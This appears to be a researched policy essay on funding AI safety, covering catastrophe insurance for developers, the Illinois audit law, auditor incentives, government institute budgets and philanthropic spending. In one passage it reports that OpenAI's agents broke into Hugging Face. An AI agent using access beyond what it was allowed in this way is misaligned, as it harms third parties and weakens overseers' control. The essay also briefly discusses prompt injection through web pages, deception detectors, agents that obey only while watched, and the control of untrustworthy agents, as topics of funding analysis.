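However, a company whose losses are insured has less reason to avoid them, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's safety efforts outweigh this effect, and Trout gives examples of both outcomes. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Car insurers ran crash tests long before the government's road-safety agency did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. But some cyber insurers reduced claims by hiring lawyers who kept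 damning information about breaches secret, and insurers covering discrimination claims concentrated on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits.

Trout concludes that insurers do most to prevent harm when their clients are few and large, the law is clear about who must pay, and a single accident could cost the insurer a huge sum. An insurer can learn what small accidents cost by waiting for claims, but learning about catastrophes that way would be too expensive, so it has to study them in advance. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record.

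Trout therefore proposes a narrow law. Only the few leading developers would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover, and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the amount insured. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, and if they refused, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool.

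Developers could afford this insurance. If the same prices applied to $2 billion of cover, each developer would pay $120–200 million a year, which is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annual sales at its mid-2026 rate.

A mutual would also have a reason to pay for shared research, because a discovery that prevented an accident at any member would save the mutual money. Trout's model is the American nuclear industry, whose companies founded a mutual and an inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A company must belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's insurance, and its inspection results affect its premiums. The inspectors once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damning information to the government regulator. But the industry already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer when Three Mile Island happened, so the example supports a mutual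 backed by inspectors and a regulator much more than it supports insurance in general.

One weakness in Trout's argument is that a mutual that owes at most $2 billion after a disaster has less to lose than a developer worth $800 billion, so it has less financial reason to prevent one. Trout partly concedes this when he says the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. His case rests more on attention and cooperation. The mutual would have no product to rush to market, its staff would work only on catastrophes, and it would consider the benefit of research to every member. These advantages are plausible, but nobody has measured them for AI.

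The mutual would also pay for only some kinds of research. Trout expects it to support methods of controlling untrustworthy agents and tests for dangerous abilities. He doesn't expect it to finance speculative new ways of building AI, which would not affect its members' existing products. Insurers also have more trouble preventing losses that criminals cause, since criminals change their methods. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not finance the paper.

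### The AI insurance on sale

By late 2025 several companies were selling insurance for AI products. Trout lists his own employer, the start-ups Armilla AI, Testudo and AiShelter, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. Their policies covered small and medium-sized accidents that hurt a product's customers. Insurance brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as losses from invented facts or copyright violations. However, insurers had begun to write exclusions for AI.

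Existing insurance provides limited cover for catastrophes. Nearly all policies exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Even companies that buy several very large policies have at most about $20 billion of cover in total.

So the insurance on sale mainly adds a second source of demand for work that customers already wanted. An insurer that covers a business against its agent's mistakes has a reason to ask how the developer trained the agent, and to refuse cover for one that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. This strengthens demand for agents that stay within their instructions, but it does little for people who have no contract with anyone involved.

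### What audit laws make developers buy

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make AI developers hire outside auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law, SB 315, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for a yearly audit of whether they have followed it. The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Developers must show the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish.

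This guarantees auditors some sales, but only of a limited service. The audit compares a company with its own published standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. An auditor could also approve a developer without testing its model. The plan must cover evaluations by outsiders, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill. If a developer promises to use independent testers, the audit gives it a reason to keep hiring them. The audit requirement therefore creates customers for independent testing before release only to the extent that developers write such testing into their plans.

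The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. At its mid-2026 pace, Anthropic sells $3 million worth of its products in about 35 minutes. A developer that complies will probably do so because it fears bad publicity.

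California took a different approach in 2026, with two laws that set standards for people who sell audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These laws may help a developer find a competent auditor, but a voluntary system does not require it to look for one. Trout questioned the case for SB 813 when it was still a bill, because companies were already buying and selling assurance about everyday AI faults.

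The EU AI Act has much larger fines but a weaker requirement to hire outside evaluators. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their global annual revenue, which would be about $1.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's sales. The act lets developers test their own models, but those that follow the accompanying voluntary code of practice are expected to use outside evaluators in many cases.

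On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking the law. A testing group should be slower to hire staff in response to the accord than in response to the Illinois law, even though the law's first audits are more than a year away.

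### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient, just as a tester does who wants to be hired again. Few developers have over $500 million in revenue, so one lost client could be a large part of an auditor's income. More competition between auditors might not help, because developers could look for the most lenient one. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, at least as much for consulting as for auditing, and Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

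Illinois requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Such rules can stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor can still want to keep the developer as a client. The law also makes a lenient audit hard to discover. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards.

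A government could correct much of this by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fund to which all the developers contribute. The developers would still bear the cost, but an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing them. Giving a regulator the full report would also help, because another expert could then repeat part of the work. Without such changes, developers who are required to buy audits may look for easy ones.

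### Companies that sell safety

Some founders expect safety to become an industry. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post that looked ahead to 2024 and 2025, listed possible buyers. Developers might pay outsiders to attack their models and find faults, and businesses that use AI might pay to protect their data. Regulators would need tools to check compliance. Some companies were already selling products, including Lakera, whose software protects AI applications from hidden instructions and leaks.

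The amount of money this industry has attracted is hard to estimate. Apart contrasted $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that much of the larger sum paid for reliability, security, monitoring and better alignment methods, and someone replying for Apart agreed. Neither figure measures investment in companies that sell safety. Any such total would depend heavily on which companies count, since Apart's examples range from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and the engineering group Siemens.

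People who favour profit-making safety companies argue that a company with a useless product soon runs out of buyers, while a researcher can spend years on a method nobody uses as long as a foundation funds it. Investors also have far more money than foundations, and a successful product can reach thousands of businesses that would never read a research paper. Once a product exists, a government can require it, as happened with airbags.

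Their opponents reply that a company that needs sales this year will drop its work on rare disasters and improve whatever makes buyers feel safe. Apart supports commercial safety work but warns founders that "investors invest for profit" and advises them to delay taking outside money so that they keep control.

Which side is right depends on whether buyers can check that a product works. A business considering a filter against hidden instructions can send it a thousand known attacks and count how many get through. With a deception detector, it sees only that the alarm rarely sounds, which could mean that its AI system is honest or that the detector doesn't work. Published test scores may not resolve this, given the flaws that Wang and colleagues found in them. Competition should therefore reward better filters, but it may reward whichever deception detectors are sold most confidently, so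 revenue from detectors is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

### How far cybersecurity supports the case for profit

Cybersecurity is the favourite example of people who expect the market to provide safety. Computer break-ins became expensive, companies paid for protection, and a large industry grew up with little help from donors. Insurers added to the pressure by refusing to cover clients that lacked basic defences, such as a second proof of identity at login. They also coped well in 2017, when an attack called NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses. According to Trout, the cyber insurance industry paid out only 32% of its premiums in claims that year.

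The comparison works for AI faults that are frequent and hurt the buyer. A company hit by cybercriminals loses its own files and working days, so it knows what protection is worth, and attacks happen often enough for it to learn which products work. An AI agent that a stranger can trick into sending away its owner's files is the same kind of problem. Donors can probably leave most of the work on that fault to companies.

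Cybersecurity is much weaker evidence that markets can handle rare disasters and harm to outsiders. One company's weak defences can let an attacker reach others, and Trout notes that companies deciding separately are likely to invest far too little in security. Decades after the first cyber policies, the vast majority still have low limits or exclude various kinds of catastrophe, although clients clearly want more cover. This gap suggests that the market has not solved the problem of rare, widespread harm in cybersecurity.

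### Treaty verification still has no buyer

None of these rules creates a customer for methods of verifying an AI treaty. A court can't hold a developer liable because two governments failed to reach an agreement, and no insurer loses money because nobody can inspect a foreign data centre. The auditors in Illinois will check a company's promises about its own models. Apart listed monitoring computing under a treaty as a commercial opportunity, with governments as the buyers, but governments have little reason to buy when no treaty is in prospect.

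In the meantime, a start-up might try to sell a related product, such as a tamper-resistant record of what a data centre's chips have been doing. This could help an auditor confirm a developer's claims or a cloud company reassure its clients. Those buyers would be dealing mostly with companies that wanted to pass the inspection. Treaty inspectors would need a device that still worked against a government with the money and motive to defeat it, and no customer is paying for that extra protection yet.

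## Checking whether governments fill the gap

Governments pay for most neglected-disease research. They could also pay for the AI safety work that developers would leave undone even with liability and audit laws.

### What a state gains and what it fears

A government has reason to count harm to its citizens that a developer ignores. In the worked model, a developer that could lose $800 billion spent $2.08 billion on preventing a $5 trillion disaster. If the damage falls on countries in proportion to their economies, the United States bears about a quarter of it, or $1.25 trillion. A US government that cared only about this loss would want $1 billion × ln 12.5 = $2.53 billion of safety work. It would add about $450 million to the developer's spending, cutting the chance of disaster from 0.125% to 0.08%. Counting the full $5 trillion loss would justify $3.91 billion of safety work.

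Britain, with about 3% of the world economy, would want only $405 million of safety work. The developer already spends more than that, so Britain would pay nothing and still be protected, which economists call free-riding. Government money can also replace the developer's own spending, so it achieves more when it pays for work no developer would fund.

Security agencies have a further reason to pay, because they want to know what a foreign power or a criminal could do with a new model. Under the US spending deal for the 2026 fiscal year, the national standards agency, NIST, is to evaluate American and Chinese AI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Fox (2025) argues in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that national security also makes the spending easier to pass, since politicians of every party want to prevent engineered pandemics and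 attacks on power grids.

The main reason for governments to hold back is fear of losing a race. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. This fear is a much stronger reason to avoid rules that delay a country's own developers than to refuse research grants, which delay nobody. A government might still prefer to spend the grant money on speeding up its industry.

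### Which parts of safety are global public goods

A global public good, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, benefits every country, whether or not it helped pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers how far AI safety fits this description. Its 16 authors come from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions, including two Chinese universities, and they do not all agree with every point in the paper.

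They treat safe and controllable AI systems as the underlying good, much as clean air is in environmental policy. Testing methods, scientific knowledge about AI's risks and procedures for handling accidents help provide it, and countries can usually copy these from one another without using them up. But the work also needs chips, money and skilled people, which are rival and excludable. For example, a test for deception may be free to everyone, but only a few countries may have the staff to run it.

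The history of nuclear safety suggests that countries need not wait for a treaty. The Three Mile Island accident led the United States to improve its own rules, and that work later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. In climate policy, developing countries feared that limits on emissions would keep them from industrialising. They may see AI safety requirements the same way, especially if they had no part in writing them. Disease surveillance has to cover every country because an outbreak anywhere can spread across borders. Unsafe AI development could likewise endanger people far from where it takes place.

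Blomquist and colleagues also doubt whether the label is always useful. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most capable systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies may also invest less in safety research if they must pay for it and then give away the results. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. A better way to read a model's internal workings might help engineers build a stronger one, so a government might keep it from rivals even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

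The paper gives reasons to expect too little spending, but it does not measure what governments spend or what the work would be worth. It is more useful for deciding which kinds of work need several countries.

### A research finding and a common limit

One successful team is enough to produce a research finding, which other countries can copy even if their own teams failed. A common limit on training AI needs every country to comply, because a single country that does not can still train a dangerous model. Shared standards for assessing models fall between these two cases, because each country that contributes improves them. The table shows what the world gets in each case when three countries put in 10, 4 and 1 units of effort.

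| How the efforts combine | Result | Example in AI | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 10, the largest | A method for proving that a system is safe | One able and willing country |
| Aggregate effort | 15, the sum | Shared standards for assessing models | As many countries as possible |
| Weakest link | 1, the smallest | A limit on training | Every country able to break it |

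If a country free-rides on a research finding, the others lose only what it might have contributed. They lose more if it breaks a common limit, because that removes the protection they secured by complying and may give the country a lead over them. More money helps if the weakest country cannot afford to monitor its data centres, but it does little if that country could comply and prefers not to.

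A method for verifying the limit is itself a best-shot good. One government could pay to develop a tamper-resistant recorder for AI chips, even though many governments would have to accept the limit it checks. Governments might not trust a recorder designed by a rival, which is a reason to develop it jointly, but one country could begin the early research without any agreement. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn against wasting time on international agreements for things a single organisation can do.

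Safety research can be a best-shot good, where one team's success is enough for everyone, but the need for adoption can turn it into a weakest-link good, where the benefit depends on the least careful developer. A proof technique prevents few disasters if that developer ignores it, so funding the research may not be enough.

### Britain's budget is long but flat

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry, DSIT. It studies what advanced AI can do, and it develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

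Few AI safety programmes can plan so far ahead. But DSIT says the money is to "maintain current operations", and a flat budget buys less as prices rise. With 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only as much as £56.5 million does in 2026/27. The ministry's total research budget will grow faster than inflation. DSIT also describes its figures as a guide and plans to move money away from work that disappoints, so AISI's planned £240 million is not guaranteed.

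AISI pays for outside research as well as its own. Its £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, supports work on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. In its press release, the UK government presented the fund as a way to increase public confidence and so get more people to use AI, a commercial reason to pay for it. The institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic, so it pools public and private money from more than one country.

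Fox proposed something much larger, a Global Alignment Fund. He estimated that 11 countries could increase the world's spending on alignment research almost tenfold by contributing 1% of their public research budgets. His estimate relies on a rough guess that the world was spending less than $400 million a year in early 2025, but it shows how small the field is compared with ordinary science budgets.

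Britain also funds high-risk research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with £59 million, and looks for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. ARIA's total budget will rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but DSIT gives no separate figure for Safeguarded AI, so it is unclear whether the programme will receive any of the increase.

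### American money comes a year at a time

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a government loan raises this to about $15 million, and that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, but the budget figures do not depend on Transformer's opinions.

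The model predicts the reverse, with the smaller country as the free-rider. Britain's spending may bring benefits the model leaves out, such as expertise and influence over companies it does not host. The United States also has far more of the AI industry to protect.

CAISI may get more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", explaining that the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry.

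Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to fund it through its yearly spending bills. The House committee's version for 2027 would cut funding for science agencies such as NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 31%, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026), which predicts that the final figures will be closer together. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at both agencies to make America more competitive, an aim they could meet without funding any safety work.

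The NSF funds much more research overall. It received $8.8 billion for 2026 after Congress rejected a proposed 57% cut, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on the safety of AI systems, partly with philanthropic money. But it divides its budget among all the sciences, so its total budget is a poor guide to future spending on AI safety. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios expects federal research funding as a whole to fall in 2027.

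Canada's 2024 budget promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in assessing risks from general AI models. The Commission needs this help to enforce the AI Act, so its demand is more durable than a grant programme's, but the money pays for evaluation, not basic research.

### After "safety" left the names

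In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and in June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Britain announced its change, it said AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers on those subjects lost a possible funder, but there is little sign that work on severe risks suffered. AISI opened the Challenge Fund a few weeks after its renaming and the Alignment Project a few months later.

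In the United States, CAISI has continued to test and study advanced models as before, according to two people familiar with it who spoke to Transformer. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on human feedback. But CAISI has lost influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

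When CAISI does not publish a test result, officials and perhaps the developer can still use it, but other developers, foreign governments and the public cannot. The same budget therefore now produces less of a public good. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list weaknesses that AISI found, but none from CAISI. This may mean that CAISI found less, or only that nobody published what it found. A funder will learn more from what an institute is free to publish than from its name.

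### What AI company employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It soon had 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reproduces the text. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

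The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, said Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Sam Altman had also said that society might need time to "harden" against new AI capabilities (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

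This is good evidence that well-informed insiders do not expect any company to slow down on its own. It is weaker evidence about who has to pay. A developer could finance research on verification without delaying any model, and the signatories did not claim that their employers lacked the money for it. They may want the government involved for other reasons. One signatory mentioned antitrust law, which can stop competitors from agreeing to limit production. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral body to check that all of them are slowing down. Leading companies may also benefit commercially from a limit that binds their rivals.

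The signatures do not show what most employees think. By one rough count using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so many of the others may never have considered signing.

Mowshowitz supports the request, but also argues that developers spend far too little on alignment even for their own selfish interests, because safer models would sell better. If this is right, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that developers could correct without government help. The same reasoning does not apply to the tools for a joint slowdown, because no developer can sell them to its customers.

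By early October the US government had responded with the voluntary White House accord and Clayton's task force. The task force's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. The report could recommend paying for pacing tools, but a task force with this purpose is unlikely to advocate for them.

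### Voters who are themselves at risk

An AI disaster could hurt voters in Washington and London, which gives politicians there a reason to pay for prevention. They never had this reason with neglected diseases. This is the biggest political difference between the two fields, and it suggests that public money for AI safety should grow as the danger becomes more visible.

So far voters have not demanded much. Fox cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of American adults preferred safe AI development to racing ahead, but he thinks too few of them cared enough to make politicians act. In March 2025 he expected some event to make the public care within one to three years. The Hugging Face break-in came 16 months later. At a hearing the same week, Obernolte cited it to argue for a stronger CAISI, but his bill still provided $20 million.

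Voters are also more likely to reward a government for dealing with harm they can see. The US government ordered its Covid-19 vaccines only after the pandemic had begun. That worked because scientists could develop a vaccine within a year, and nobody knows whether they could solve an alignment problem as quickly. Democratic pressure will probably lead governments to fund defences against hacking well before they fund research on systems that do not exist yet. People in countries without a large AI industry, and people not yet born, have no vote in the matter.

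### Public money for the three pieces of work

Governments have little need to pay for training agents to follow everyday instructions, because developers' customers already pay for it. Public money adds more when it funds research into whether an agent obeys only while someone is watching, which the Alignment Project can support. That project is still tiny compared with the industry, and its £15 million would not cover the cost of training one leading model.

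Governments have done most in independent testing before release. Their institutes do not depend on developers' fees, so they have less reason than commercial auditors to be lenient. British taxpayers are in effect paying to check American models used worldwide. But AISI and CAISI have no legal power to make developers cooperate, and CAISI cannot publish its findings. An outside group that does publish can therefore be useful even when a government has tested the same model.

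Treaty verification still has no committed funder. DSIT's plan has no separate line for it, and Congress's instructions to NIST are about evaluating models. The UK or the US could fund some of this work from its general research budget, and neither would need a treaty or a partner to pay for the first prototypes. Until one does, the inspectors of any future agreement will have to rely on whatever donors and a few research programmes have developed.

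## Measuring philanthropy's share and what AI fortunes do to it

Government budgets for AI safety are small by the standards of public science. Philanthropy might therefore fund most of the field or only a little of it, depending on what counts as safety work and how much undisclosed money developers spend on it.

### What to count

An old estimate put the whole field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million. But one foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $43 million for technical safety that year. Its grants included $30 million of general support for OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. Counting that grant as safety spending, rather than as help for a laboratory building AI, makes the total much larger.

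Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public database lists about $28 million of technical safety grants for 2024. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $168 million for the same year, which also covers security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). Both figures may be correct, but a total that uses one for this foundation and the other for its peers would be meaningless.

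Estimates of philanthropy's share also need to separate pledges from payments. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its charitable Future Fund in 2022, the fund pledged about $160 million. It had paid about $19 million to named AI safety projects when FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back. Government budgets are more reliable than pledges, but they often cover several years, so comparing a five-year budget with one year of grants exaggerates the government's share.

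Money can also pass through several funders before anyone spends it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave out $6.67 million in 2023 and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy. Adding up both funders' grants would count that $3.1 million twice. The same can happen on a larger scale, because Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The simplest rule is to count each dollar once and credit it to its original owner.

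Investment in companies that sell safety products should be counted separately, since the investors want a profit. Five such start-ups have raised about $268 million. Developers' own spending is the hardest to handle, because leaving it out makes philanthropy look dominant and including it requires guessing the amount. It is better to calculate philanthropy's share with and without it.

### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

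One public list of AI safety funding, running to June 2026, contains 79 grants and programme budgets worth about $764 million. Its compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Five government programmes, in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia, account for $309 million, or 40% of the total. Three smaller American and European programmes raise the government share to 44%.

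So even on this list, philanthropy has paid more than governments over the whole period. The claim that governments outspent philanthropy is more plausible for 2023 alone. Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for its new AI taskforce that year, while Open Philanthropy and the next largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together gave about $88 million. But the British budget covered more than one year.

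The list also misses much of Coefficient Giving's funding, itemising only $177 million of its grants from all years. The foundation reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, which together exceed all the government money on the list. The table replaces the itemised grants with the foundation's yearly technical safety totals up to 2023 (about $277 million) and its reported commitments for 2024 and 2025.

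| Who paid | As listed | Share | With Coefficient's figures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415 million | 54% | $1,034 million | 75% |
| Governments | $339 million | 44% | $339 million | 25% |
| The developers' joint fund | $9 million | 1% | $9 million | Under 1% |

The corrected total is approximate because it uses a narrow scope for the early years and a broad one for 2024 and 2025. The list probably also misses some public money, but another $100 million of government spending would raise the government share only to 30%. Governments have become important funders since 2023, but they have not overtaken philanthropy.

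### Philanthropy's share in 2026

Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

Many of these grants pay for several years of work. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years, for example. Suppose recipients spend half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next. Coefficient's money would then pay for

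$351 million ÷ 2 + $1,000 million ÷ 2 ≈ $675 million

of work in 2026. Other donors probably add at least $225 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, appears to have directed about $177 million to reducing AI risk in the first half of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. That makes roughly $900 million from philanthropy, three-quarters of it from one foundation.

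The main government programmes come to about $125 million a year if one spreads their budgets evenly over their terms. Rounding up to $150 million allows for smaller ones. If C is what companies spend, in millions of dollars, philanthropy's share is

900 / (900 + 150 + C).

With C at zero, the share is 86%. This is philanthropy's share of the money from outside the industry.

Estimates of C used to rely on counting staff. One estimate multiplied the number of safety researchers at four companies by twice their typical salary to get $32 million a year. Anthropic had 164 employees at the time and now has about 5,300. The method also includes little for computing, which has become a huge expense.

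A newer range can start from Anthropic's computing bill, which ran at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Suppose three developers each have a bill of that size and devote 1% to 20% of it to safety, with Gan's assumed 5% as the middle case.

| Share of computing devoted to safety | Company spending | Philanthropy's share | Governments' share | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
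| 1% | $540 million | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | $2.7 billion | 24% | 4% | 72% |
| 20% | $10.8 billion | 8% | 1% | 91% |

Philanthropy could therefore be paying for anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of AI safety work. A figure for safety spending from one developer's accounts would narrow this range more than years of further work on grant lists.

In the middle row, philanthropy's share of AI safety funding is close to its 22% share for neglected-disease research. But governments fund 63% of neglected-disease research and only 4% of AI safety, where companies fund most of the rest. A donor to AI safety would have much less public money to work alongside than a donor to neglected-disease research.

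A funder can also learn little about any particular project from the companies' percentage. The top of the range would include a lot of spending on training that makes products more reliable, and none of that money would pay for a tamper-resistant recorder in a foreign data centre.

### Shares within the three pieces of work

Companies almost certainly pay for most of the training that keeps agents within their instructions, but donors pay for some related work. Since 2021, donors have supported Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that develops ways to keep an agent from doing damage even if it is trying to.

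In the public list of grants, governments provide a much larger share of the funding for testing than for the field as a whole. The list puts about $97 million under evaluations of models, of which governments provided 79%, philanthropy 12% and the developers' joint fund the rest. The government share may be too high, because the list counts the entire budgets of some national institutes as evaluations, or too low, because it files Britain's institute, the largest of them, under fieldbuilding. Either way, a donor who relied on the field-wide average would underestimate how much governments contribute to testing.

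Nobody appears to publish a figure for total funding of treaty verification. Jaan Tallinn, who finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists certification of data centres and safety controls built into AI hardware among his priorities. The fund gave $34.9 million to all its causes in 2025, so even if a tenth went to these methods, they would have received only about $3.5 million.

### What Anthropic's flotation could add

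Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to a photograph in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its owners and staff have promised large parts of that to charity, but the promises differ in who controls the money and when anyone can spend it.

The company's own contribution is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the shares. These were worth about $80 billion at $95 a share, according to TechCrunch calculations reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The fund can receive another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50%, if the board agrees. A 50% rise from the IPO price could therefore more than double the fund's value, because it would own 7% of a company worth 50% more.

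None of this money is earmarked for AI safety work. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving. The uses it has mentioned include donations to non-profits and payments to particular groups of people. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, about 0.25% of the fund's value. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, so non-profits that campaign for AI laws can't count on its support.

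Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their own shares, which would be worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This is a statement of intent, and the founders have not published how much would go to AI safety, so they could change their minds or choose other causes without breaking any promise to AI safety groups.

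Staff donations are the most likely source of new safety money. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they donate, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion. Its interviews suggested that much of this would go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. But that depends on thousands of separate decisions, and most employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

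If these donors eventually gave 10% of the $76 billion to AI safety over ten years, they would add $760 million a year, nearly doubling philanthropic spending from its 2026 level. If they gave 1%, they would add $76 million a year, less than Coefficient committed in an average week of August. It is too early to say which percentage is closer to what they will give.

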